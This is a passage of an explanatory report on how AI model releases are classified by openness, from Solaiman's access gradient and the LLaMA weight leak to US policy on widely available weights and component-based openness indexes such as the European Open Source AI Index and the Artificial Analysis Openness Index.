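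Most of the examples changed between the two editions, but Flamingo, a Google model, remained the only example of "fully closed". A table can only give examples that the public has heard of, so it is more likely to include a model that a company described in a research paper but did not release than one in heavy use inside a laboratory. The software analogies, which the 2026 edition leaves out, had suggested this internal use through the example of a hedge fund's trading algorithms. The fund runs them every day and they affect other people's money, though nobody outside the fund can access them. Losing the comparison with Microsoft Word matters less, because people who download a model's weights can alter them in ways that Word's customers cannot alter Word.

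### What a single line is good for

People still use the gradient despite its many exceptions. It succeeded in its original purpose, which was to challenge the idea that a model is either open or closed. Seger and colleagues reprinted the figure under the statement that this choice is a "false dichotomy". A few months later, *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) assessed the risks of foundation models along a "gradient of access". Six levels are enough to refute the two-way choice, because a model behind an API is clearly neither fully open nor fully closed.

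Some authors still use only two categories when they want a simple definition. Kapoor and colleagues cite Solaiman but deliberately reduce the options to two for their analysis of risk. *PRISM* (2024), a framework for the safety of open models, also mentions the gradient but defines only open and closed models. It describes closed models as those that people access through an API, which leaves out the first level of Solaiman's gradient, where models such as Gopher and Imagen were not accessible to outsiders at all.

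The gradient is also easy to use. Anyone can place a model on it from public information and explain the result in a sentence. More detailed schemes require much more information. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal from October, has three axes for what a system can do and a fourth for its declared use and its safety. To fill in the safety part, an assessor would need to know whether the system had passed tests for dangerous capabilities, whether its safeguards survive deliberate retraining, what records the developer keeps and whether there have been incidents. This detail suits the proposal's aim of deciding how much access a system should have, but collecting it would be a lot of work for someone who only wants to describe a release in a lecture.

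The remaining danger is that people reprint the examples along with the levels. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, reproduces the gradient to show how many strategies companies follow, and sensibly labels the placements "as of 2023". Foster also lists newer releases in which a company published the weights of an old or lightweight model and withheld its best one. Google did this with Gemma, xAI with Grok-1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss only a month before the paper came out, so anyone who took the reprinted figure as current would have missed the company's return to downloadable language models.

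## The LLaMA leak and the category of "widely available" weights

Meta's release of its language model LLaMA in February 2023 fell between two levels of Solaiman's gradient, because people could download the weights but only with Meta's approval. The weights leaked a week later. Over the following year, both the US government and a large group of researchers chose a simpler division, between models whose weights are "widely available" and all others.

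### From approved researchers to everyone

In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta presented four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It called the release public but said it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, industry laboratories, and people at government and civil-society organisations. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta said it was sharing the weights because few researchers had the resources to train or run the largest language models, which made it hard for them to work out why such models are biased or invent facts. It argued that more of them could run and retrain smaller models.

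On Friday 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. The link spread quickly, and according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone asked Meta to add it to the company's code page. Because Meta was already giving the files to approved applicants, they could leak without anyone breaking into its servers. That is presumably why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no confirmed theft of model weights.

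Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by how it had released the model. It also began asking websites to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)* on Hugging Face, osanseviero told the owner of one page that Meta had requested a takedown, and invited both sides to discuss it in public.

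On 20 March a contractor for Meta sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which targeted a repository with a script for downloading LLaMA from elsewhere. GitHub applied the notice to the original repository and other users' copies of it, 403 in all. These repositories contained the script, not the model weights, so removing them made LLaMA a little harder to find but did not affect the weights already on people's computers. Meta based the notice on copyright, which Chae and colleagues argue may not protect model weights.

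### Why approval controls only the first copy

The provider of a hosted model can check a user's permission at every request, but a developer of gated weights checks only once, when it hands over the file. After that, as with Stable Diffusion, any recipient can pass the file to people the developer has not approved.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, as OpenAI noted in 2019. If each approved researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 researchers and about 63% with 1,000. Careful vetting lowers the risk from each researcher, but the total risk rises again as the programme reaches more of them.

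After 3 March, LLaMA was still gated in that Meta decided who had permission to use it, but Meta no longer controlled who could get it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that this was "the worst place of all", because the model remained relatively closed to the general public while any malicious person who looked for it could get it. A university that respected the terms still had to apply and wait. Meserole's description leaves out the hobbyists and researchers who used leaked copies harmlessly, but he is right that the remaining restrictions fell mainly on people who obeyed them.

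Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley thought Meta should have anticipated the leak. In a 6 June letter to Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023), they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and called the release itself "unrestrained and permissive". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment instead. They also objected that LLaMA had few safeguards. LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT had refused to write.

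VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. Because gated weights were hard to contain, Meta largely dropped its restrictions on access with Llama 2. It released the model in July, with weights available outside academia under a licence that allowed some commercial use.

### "Widely available" in American policy

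On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI with a section on "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

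The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), explains "widely available" only through an example, "such as when they are publicly posted on the internet". It mentions substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as people removing a model's safeguards. This section of the order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations, but it restricted nobody.

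The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the consultation. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), admitted that "wide availability" had no clear definition. NTIA asked whether to set a threshold, such as 10,000 or a million people and organisations holding the weights. It received 332 comments and published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The definition in that report sets no numerical threshold and covers models whose weights the developers or others have "released openly to the public", through a download or by other means.

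NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting such weights, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It looked at marginal risk, the danger that downloadable weights add beyond what closed models and other technology already pose. NTIA's *Recommendations* also argued that a ban would cut off much of the evidence the government needed. The agency proposed that officials collect evidence on particular risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and then act, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

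NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the period between a closed model gaining an ability and a downloadable model matching it. A restriction works best during that period, because afterwards people already have weights with that ability. NTIA also found that the executive order's size condition was becoming outdated. Llama 3 8B was too small to qualify as a dual-use model, but it beat Llama 2 70B, which was large enough, on several benchmarks. Some tools for designing biological molecules are smaller still, with only hundreds of millions of parameters.

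President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* notes. The thresholds have not appeared either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that US and British government bodies recognise restrictions on releasing weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.

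The Biden administration also wrote the two-way split into export law shortly before leaving office, this time with the burden on closed models. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), by the law firm Akin, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control did not cover published weights. It also did not cover any model that took less computation to train than the most advanced published model, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

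Suppose the most advanced published model had taken 100 units of computation. A closed model that took 90 would be exempt. If somebody then published a model that took 150, a closed model that took 140 would become exempt, although nothing about it had changed. This is reasonable, since there is little point in stopping the export of weights that are weaker than those anyone can download. But it means a company could loosen the controls on its competitors by publishing a model.

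Companies had 120 days from the rule's publication on 15 January to comply. On 13 May, two days before that period ended, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. The announcement did not itself rescind the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that the bureau had not specifically addressed the status of the controls on weights. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to rule on the press release's legal standing. In June 2026, the government restricted foreign access to particular models by sending a directive to Anthropic.

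### The argument for two categories

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues defended a two-way split, using nearly the same test as the executive order. Under their definition, the developer of an open model may withhold the code and data, forbid some uses, and exclude some users, for instance by age. They cite the first LLaMA as evidence that limits on users are hard to enforce, so weights released to a restricted group may in effect be available to everyone.

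They then list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Most of the properties come with qualifications that affect how sharp the division is.

| Property | What changes when weights are widely available | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Broader access | People can obtain the model without the developer's approval | They still need the skill and hardware to run it |
| Greater customisability | Users can fine-tune the model, shrink it or remove its safeguards | Some closed models allow fine-tuning, which can also weaken safeguards |
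| Local use | A hospital or bank can run the model without sending data to the developer | Users who rent another company's servers have to trust that company |
| No way to rescind access | Existing copies stay with whoever holds them | The developer and hosting sites can still block some new downloads |
| Weaker monitoring | The developer does not see what people do with the model | Companies that host particular models could help monitor them |

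The fourth property is the strongest reason for having only two categories. A company can make a hosted model downloadable whenever it likes, but release has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it. Staged release, approved-user lists and changes of policy all depend on the developer keeping some control over the next step, and publishing the weights ends that control. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has two options, even though there are finer differences within each.

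Nobody can recall widely available weights, but how much this matters in practice depends on the model. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request can have some effect. If a model needs a rack of expensive processors, its developer may be able to persuade the few companies that run it to stop, or sue them. The category "widely available" also includes models that thousands of people keep on their laptops, for which this approach is hopeless.

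Kapoor and colleagues also do not treat open models as dangerous by definition. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly failed to compare the risk from open models with that from closed models or existing tools such as web search. The two categories identify where a developer loses control but don't settle whether that loss is justified.

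### Tiers that depend on demonstrated safety

In *Beyond the Binary*, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reject the division as a guide to what developers should do. They think it puts very different models together. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times as large as others. They want access to depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be, and describe several options without numbering them:

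- Most models could remain available for anyone to download.
- Scientifically valuable models above a safety threshold could go out as gated downloads, to researchers who meet security standards like those for medical databases such as UK Biobank.
- Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them run experiments without receiving the weights.
- Some future models might be too risky for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

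To make this work, developers would have to test models against specific threats before release. Government safety institutes would write the testing methods and risk thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers could present a safety case, a structured argument that supports precise claims about a model's safety with evidence. They also call for research into safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which could eventually allow more capable models to be released in more open tiers.

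The proposal does not set thresholds or specify who would decide if a developer and a safety institute disagreed, or what would oblige a developer to take part. Özcan and colleagues recognise that the institutes have different mandates and that Singapore's, for example, focuses more on particular applications than on the most advanced models. The download tier for credentialed researchers resembles Meta's approach with LLaMA but has stricter conditions. Those conditions should make each recipient less likely to leak the file, but one leak would still be enough to make the weights widely available.

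A tier also offers little protection if another company publishes an equivalent model. In an example from *Beyond the Binary*, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4, which it kept closed, might carry a high risk of helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks published in July 2025. General benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But if it was, keeping Opus 4 closed didn't stop people from getting similar help from R1.

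The phrase "demonstrated safety" is also hard to apply. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If a developer must prove safety before publishing weights, the most capable models may never qualify, but if it only has to pass a set of tests, the outcome depends heavily on the choice of tests.

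### Judging a release before it happens

In the 2026 work, Zhang agrees that "open" and "closed" are reductive categories but keeps them because developers still have to decide whether to release the weights. He is concerned that developers test a model without first specifying who might misuse it. A model that gives a beginner little help with a biological weapon might save a trained biologist months of work, so two evaluations of the same model can reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

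He proposes describing a possible attacker by six attributes, each with several levels: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and the time available. Evaluators would write down the profile before testing, as medical researchers register a plan of analysis before a clinical trial. This would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

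This is useful for any model and more urgent for downloadable ones, because the developer cannot recall the weights if it guessed wrong. The senators asked Meta whether it had assessed how likely LLaMA was to reach people other than approved researchers, and what the consequences would be. Their questions suggest that an evaluation of gated weights should also profile people who might get them without approval.

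OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which Zhang describes, show how hard the final judgement remains. The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on questions about practical laboratory work relevant to biological risks. Downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. The evaluators concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological-risk capabilities, and OpenAI released it.

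As with the steps of GPT-2's release, each new model becomes the baseline for the next, because a company can point to comparable models already online and argue that one more makes little difference. Under the 2025 export rule, each advanced model that somebody published could likewise raise the limit for closed models. Zhang's profiles would make such comparisons more precise, but he leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to future work, so developers still have to decide that themselves.

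### How wide is "widely"?

Nobody can measure a number like NTIA's 10,000 holders, because people share torrents and private copies without reporting them, and counts from a hosting site miss everything that happens elsewhere. The number of holders is also a poor guide to how many people could get the weights. If a file is on a public website and only 50 people have downloaded it, another person can still get it in an afternoon. Conversely, a company could give the weights to 10,000 vetted laboratories that all kept them secure, and nobody else could get them. A better test is whether a stranger can obtain the weights without anyone's permission.

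By that test, LLaMA's weights were widely available from 3 March 2023. The wording of American policy is less clear. The executive order's example, weights "publicly posted on the internet", fits the leak well because it does not depend on who posted them. The later phrase "released openly to the public" could mean a deliberate act by the developer, and Meta had released LLaMA only to approved people. NTIA did consider accidental releases during its consultation, when it asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that had become widely available "either inadvertently or purposely".

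Whether a leak should count probably depends on what the category is for. Someone assessing misuse should count it, because a criminal can do the same things with a leaked copy as with an authorised one. It should count for less in an assessment of benefits, because a hospital or start-up could not lawfully build a product on leaked LLaMA weights, which meant that much of the innovation and competition people expect from open models did not come with the leak. Intention matters in deciding whom to blame, although the senators held Meta responsible for failing to prepare for distribution that was foreseeable "even if unauthorized".

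Under a rule like the export control, it would matter more whether leaked weights counted as published. If they did, a thief who posted one company's best closed model could exempt every weaker closed model from control. If they did not, the government would keep restricting models weaker than one anybody could download.

How people get the weights also doesn't show whether the developer agreed to release them. According to NTIA, the French company Mistral AI deliberately published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent. The leaked LLaMA weights spread through the same file-sharing system. Someone who found both torrents would have had much the same practical access to both models, but only Mistral had agreed to it.

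### Downloadable weights from China

American policy from 2023 to early 2025 was largely about keeping weights from reaching criminals or other countries. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report about weights coming into the United States from China. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026), the report found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

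The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models. Their category therefore depends on the developer's nationality as well as on whether the weights can be downloaded, so the government could restrict one model and encourage another with the same licence, size and download page.

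How well this category fits depends on the risk. Running a Chinese model's weights on an American server largely keeps customers' data from reaching a Chinese company, so a model offered through an API from China would be the greater concern for data privacy. Running the weights locally doesn't remove unwanted behaviour that a developer trained into them. A ban on Chinese models would also need a rule for derivatives, since an American company can download a Chinese model, fine-tune it and sell the result under its own name.

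## Indexes that score openness component by component

Some researchers grade each component of a release separately and add up the grades, instead of using the single test of "widely available weights" or the fixed order of Solaiman's gradient. Anyone can then see how each component contributed to the total. The total still depends on which components are included and how much each one counts, and the main indexes differ on both.

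### Fourteen dimensions and three grades

In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse divide openness into 14 dimensions. The two researchers, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, had been ranking chat models this way on their *Opening up ChatGPT* leaderboard since July 2023. Several dimensions concern instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a base model, which only continues text, to follow requests.

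| Group | Dimension | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Code | All source code for processing data and training the model |
| | Base model data | Every training dataset open for inspection |
| | Base model weights | Weights shared and the training procedure open for inspection |
| | Instruction-tuning data | Every dataset used in tuning open for inspection |
| | Instruction-tuned weights | Final weights fully available |
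| Documentation | Code documentation | Covers every component |
| | Architecture | Full account of the system and how it was trained |
| | Preprint | An archived paper covering all parts of the system |
| | Peer-reviewed paper | Covers data, training and tuning |
| | Model card | Comprehensive summary of the model and its evaluation |
| | Datasheet | Comprehensive account of how the data was collected and selected |
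| Access | Package | An installable release in a software repository |
| | API | Open to anyone without restrictions |
| | Licence | Open-source or "responsible AI" licence covering the whole system |

A system scores 1 point (open), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (closed) on each of 14 equally weighted dimensions. A commercial API, for example, earns half a point. Anyone can propose a grade with a link to evidence, which must come from the developer, and an expert reviews the grade before publication.

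For image generators, most of which have no instruction tuning, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replace the two tuning dimensions with watermarking and the filtering of users' requests. They grade what the developer discloses about these measures, so a developer that clearly states it uses no watermark gets full marks.

They illustrate the method with two models that their developers called open source. BigScience's BloomZ came with its training code, a detailed account of its data and several peer-reviewed papers. Meta's Llama 2 came with scripts for running the model and weights that users could get only by submitting a consent form. Meta described the training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

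### The 2024 survey and the charge of open-washing

The survey covered 40 text generators and six image generators whose developers described them as open. OLMo Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), BloomZ and LLM360's AmberChat ranked near the top. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators came with little beyond their weights, and some of these scored barely higher than ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed reference point. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low. For most models in the bottom half, the developers described the training data only in generic terms. Stable Diffusion was the most open of the image generators.

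The sample leaves out models that nobody advertised as open, so it is better evidence about developers' claims than about how open AI models are in general. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also admit that their check of training data is fairly superficial. Even the most open developers in the survey often described their data without sharing it directly.

They accuse many of these companies of "open-washing", or taking credit for openness while withholding the information outsiders need to examine a model. Typically, in what they call "release by blogpost", a company announces an "open source" model with a table of good benchmark results but publishes no scientific paper and says little about the data. Much of the press repeats the claim. In their view, this draws attention and money away from smaller groups that publish everything. They compare it to fair-trade coffee, where large companies adopted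 the label and then weakened the standard behind it.

Each grade links to a public document, so there is strong evidence that claims and releases often don't match. The evidence about motives is weaker. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think many companies keep data descriptions vague to avoid legal scrutiny, but a company might also want to keep a successful recipe from its competitors. People can do a lot with weights alone, so a developer that advertises "open weights" and provides them has not misled anyone.

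### The European Open Source AI Index

In February 2025 the same researchers launched the European Open Source AI Index, a larger public database of generative models that their developers call open. A small team at Radboud maintains it. According to its guidelines, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, each entry generally describes the newest version and largest size in a model family, which "fails to capture how models have evolved over time".

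The clearest case of open-washing in the European Open Source AI Index is Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton. Proton called Lumo open source, but the index found nothing open about it when assessing it in August 2025. That December, the index criticized Mistral's third generation of models, whose weights Mistral had released, on the grounds that Europe needs data more than further weights. This criticism is about what companies should publish and doesn't show that Mistral misdescribed its models.

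The team has changed the criteria since 2024. To get full marks for base model weights, a developer used to need an open training procedure as well as published weights, but now the weights are enough. The licence test has become stricter. In 2024 a "responsible AI" licence, which prohibits harmful uses, could earn full marks. The newer guidelines accept only licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, and these must cover the data and training code too. BloomZ's weights have a responsible AI licence, so its licence grade should fall from open to partial under the new wording, even though BigScience has changed nothing.

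The European Open Source AI Index has also dropped two criteria, the package and the API. It described 14 criteria in July 2025, but its model entries had only 12 by April 2026. As a result, the six documentation criteria make up half of an equally weighted total, up from about 43%.

### Classes instead of a total

The Model Openness Framework, a 2024 proposal associated with the Linux Foundation, starts from a similar list of components but doesn't add up marks. It sorts models into three classes, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

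- **Class III, Open Model**, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, such as a model card, a technical report and evaluation results.
- **Class II, Open Tooling**, adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model, along with the evaluation data.
- **Class I, Open Science**, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and a research paper.

In *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, a guide for the European index, Kalra (2025) explains that the framework separates completeness (which components the developer released) from openness (the licences on them). A developer needs both to reach a class. Extra components can't make up for a missing one, so a model with excellent data and code but no published weights would not reach even Class III. The rule also means that two models in the same class can differ a good deal.

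The Open Source Initiative used the framework's component names in a checklist for its pass-or-fail definition of open-source AI. In a 2024 paper on the risks and opportunities of open-source generative AI, Eiras and colleagues also graded the components of 40 language models separately.

### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025. The index gives up to three points for each of six items and converts the total, out of 18, to a score out of 100. Two items cover the weights, two the training data and two the methods. The company grades the data used in pre-training (the long first stage of training) and post-training (everything after it) separately, then averages the two grades.

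The company's published grades for two models show how this works. The Nemotron model is from Nvidia, and Olmo 3 is from Ai2.

| Item, each out of 3 | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 |
| Licence on weights | 2 | 3 |
| Access to training data | 2 | 3 |
| Licence on training data | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of methods | 3 | 3 |
| Training code and its licence | 1 | 3 |
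| **Total out of 18** | **12** | **16** |
| **Score out of 100** | **67** | **89** |

Nemotron gets two points for data access because Nvidia described its full data mix and released a substantial part of it, including more than a trillion pre-training tokens. Ai2 released all of its data, but Olmo 3 loses two points because the data licence requires users to credit the source.

No model scored 100 when the index launched. On a 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, 14 models tie for first place at 89, and all of them lose the same two points over attribution. Crediting a dataset is a minor burden for most users, so the gap between 89 and 100 has little bearing on whether they could study or rebuild the model.

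At the other end, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano score 6 out of 100, or one point out of 18. Artificial Analysis's specification gives one point for access to a closed model if its API hides some of the output, and two if the API shows all of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets all six points for its weights and their licence, and none for its data. Those six points alone are worth 33 out of 100. On the 2024 Radboud list, the two dimensions for weights make up only 14% of the total.

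### One model on two indexes

K2 Think V2, which LLM360 released in January 2026, is among the 14 models at the top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Its score of 89 is made up as follows:

- 6 points for downloadable weights under a permissive licence
- 3 points for access to all the training data
- 1 point for the data licence
- 6 points for the methods and training code

Olmo 3.1 32B Think has the same score for the same reasons. The European Open Source AI Index, however, placed the OLMo family fourth and the K2 family thirteenth in its list of text models on 27 August 2026.

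Most of the difference seems to come from documentation. The European Open Source AI Index's *K2* entry, from April 2026, links to datasets, weights and training code. But it lists a blog post instead of a preprint, no peer-reviewed paper and only "some information" for the datasheet, and the reviewer calls the dataset licences "complicated". The index's *OLMo* entry lists a preprint that "goes into impressive detail", a conference paper and well-documented datasheets. Artificial Analysis considers whether a developer disclosed its methods, but gives no extra credit for peer review or a standard datasheet.

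The notes allow a rough estimate of K2 Think V2's total. If it gets nothing for the preprint and the paper, half a point each for the datasheet and the licences, and full marks on the other eight criteria, it scores 9 out of 12 under the 2024 marking rule, or 75 out of 100.

Even this estimate depends on which documents count. K2 Think V2 builds on the model described on LLM360's *K2-V2-Instruct* page, which links to a technical report. A reviewer who accepted that report as a partial preprint would raise the estimate to 79. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* lets a developer declare which components are unchanged from an earlier release, so documentation can carry over to an update.

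The indexes also treat licences differently. Artificial Analysis gives no points for weights under a research-only licence and one point if the licence allows commercial use with attribution. The European guidelines class a model as closed on this criterion if it has no licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, whether or not commercial use is allowed. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* entry lists a modified MIT licence, which is not approved.

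### How the choice of weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose an index grades two hypothetical models on four components, each from 0 to 1. Model A has downloadable weights under a permissive licence, but its developer publishes no data or training code. Model B's developer publishes all the data and code under a licence that forbids commercial use, and gives the weights to anyone who fills in a form.

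| | Model A | Model B | Equal shares | Shares for a start-up | Shares for a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Training data | 0 | 1 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Training code | 0 | 1 | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Licence | 1 | 0 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| **Score of A** | | | **50** | **80** | **30** |
| **Score of B** | | | **62.5** | **40** | **80** |

With equal shares, B scores higher than A. A start-up that wants to sell a product cares most about the model weights and the licence, and with its shares A scores twice as high as B. A researcher who wants to know how a model learned something would score B far higher. In general, A scores higher whenever the share for the licence plus half the share for the model weights is larger than the combined share for data and code.

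Giving every component equal weight is also a choice. A list with separate lines for a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper counts scientific publication twice. If its editors merged the two lines, a model without papers would rise in the ranking, even though every line would still have equal weight.

If one model scores at least as well as another on every component, its total can't be lower, whatever share each component gets. In the 2024 comparison, BloomZ matched or beat Llama 2 on each dimension that the researchers discuss, so no choice of shares would put Llama 2 first. It therefore makes sense to compare two models component by component before looking at their totals. The totals matter only when each model is ahead on some component, and the ranking then depends on the shares.

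Liesenfeld and Dingemanse anticipated this problem. They describe several ways to simplify a full table of grades: adding them into a score, dividing the score into bands like the energy labels on refrigerators, splitting models into open and closed, or looking at only one feature. They predict that companies will lobby to give the most weight to the dimensions that are easiest to satisfy, and they call their own diagram of these options "a manual for lobbyists" as well as a means to counter them. Publishing the grades behind each total partly protects against this lobbying, because anyone can then recalculate the ranking with different weights.

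### Judging openness by purpose

If the right weights depend on the user, an index could drop the single ranking and ask what each group needs. Kalra does this for five fields:

- **Research** relies on reproducing results, so code, data, weights and detailed documentation matter most.
- **Law** is concerned with licences and with documentation of where the data came from, and less with the raw data itself.
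- **Finance and healthcare** need models that regulators and internal auditors can examine, even if the public can't.
- **Security** work needs good internal records, since full publication may help attackers.
- **Music and art** are concerned with rights, attribution and the origin of the training material.

These differences affect both what an index should record and how it should weight each item. A bank that gives its regulator complete access to a private model would score close to zero on every public index, even though it might satisfy everything Kalra lists for finance.

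Kalra nevertheless ends by recommending full scientific openness for everyone, arguing that the fields depend on one another. Records of where data came from, for example, help both a copyright lawyer and a researcher looking for bias. The recommendation works for people who need information about a model, but less well for security, where Kalra has just described full exposure as a risk, or for a hospital whose training data includes patients' records. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, does not presume that any particular score is best, since safety, competition or legal duties may justify withholding something.

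Surveys are another way to find out what people need. MusGO, the index of music generators, drew on a survey of researchers who work on music and computing. According to Kalra and Dingemanse (2025), the researchers considered open code, weights and documentation more essential than some other attributes. The survey gives the shares a basis other than the editors' preferences, but the answers reflect who took part, and musicians whose recordings are in the training data might put the data first.

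In their March 2026 paper on scientific inference, Michaelov and colleagues start with the conclusion a researcher wants to draw and ask how open a model must be to support it. Repeating the prime-number test requires a fixed copy of the model, while checking for leaked test questions requires the training data. The same model can therefore be open enough for one study and too closed for another, and neither researcher can tell from a total score of 75 or 89 whether the model is open enough. Neither the European index nor the Artificial Analysis index has a separate line for the tokenizer or the inference code, which Michaelov and colleagues require of an open-weight model.

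Data shows most clearly why purpose matters. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes four things a developer might disclose:

| What the developer discloses | Who or what it mainly helps |
|---|---|
| A list of data sources | People checking whether their rights were respected |
| The exact proportions of the mixture | Theoretical evaluation |
| The filtering method | Replication |
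| The full dataset | Open-source development |

The European index accepts any one of these as satisfactory. A developer that publishes only a list of websites could get credit for its data even though nobody could use the list to train a model. Blankvoort acknowledges this and advises users to check whether the disclosure meets their needs. He also warns that developers sometimes claim full openness for a model built on someone else's tuned model without disclosing the data used in the earlier tuning.

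### How component lists age

The 2024 list is designed for models built in two main stages, base-model training and instruction tuning. By 2026, developers were also publishing, or conspicuously withholding, components that don't fit neatly into either stage.

Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many newer models write out before they answer, are the first example. Someone running downloaded weights can read these steps, but a company hosting a model can hide them or show only a summary. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* reports that developers criticised Google and OpenAI for hiding the raw text, and complained of having to debug "blind". Artificial Analysis added this to its index by scoring APIs that show all their output one point higher than APIs that hide some of it. The European index has no such criterion, and has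 had no obvious place for one since it dropped its API criterion.

Reinforcement-learning environments are harder to fit in, and neither index has a line for them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score. For programming, the environment might include the problem, a computer on which the model can run code, and hidden tests that decide whether the solution works. Much of this is working software, so a file of training examples doesn't fully describe it. Artificial Analysis counts the algorithms under disclosure of methods, while the European Open Source AI Index lists Ai2's reinforcement-learning dataset under "End User Model Data". The European index uses its standard headings even for *Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code*, a model Ai2 made specifically to study this kind of training.

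Other parts of recent releases also lack their own lines. LLM360 published separate data for "midtraining", a stage between pre-training and instruction tuning. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* announcement says the release includes checkpoints and training logs, both of which are valuable to anyone studying how a model learns.

| Part of a release | European index, 2026 | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
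| Reasoning traces from a hosted model | No line | Affects the grade for access to closed models |
| Reinforcement-learning data | Under end-user model data | Under post-training data |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | No line | No line |
| Midtraining data | No separate line | No separate line |
| Checkpoints and training logs | No line | No line |

Broad headings have helped the European index stay current. The 2024 list had an item for "instruction tuning data", and the later version covers all the data behind the model that people use, which can include new kinds of training without another revision. But a broad heading can hide a gap. A developer could publish every programming problem it used and keep the hidden tests private. Outsiders would have what looks like the full dataset but could not repeat the training, and neither rubric clearly states how to grade that release.

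Adding a line for environments would create a different problem, because older models would need a grade too. BloomZ learned from a fixed collection of examples, so a zero would lower its score for not publishing a reinforcement-learning environment it never had. The European guidelines allow editors to leave an inapplicable field blank, but then BloomZ and Olmo 3 would have different maximum scores, so their totals would no longer be directly comparable.

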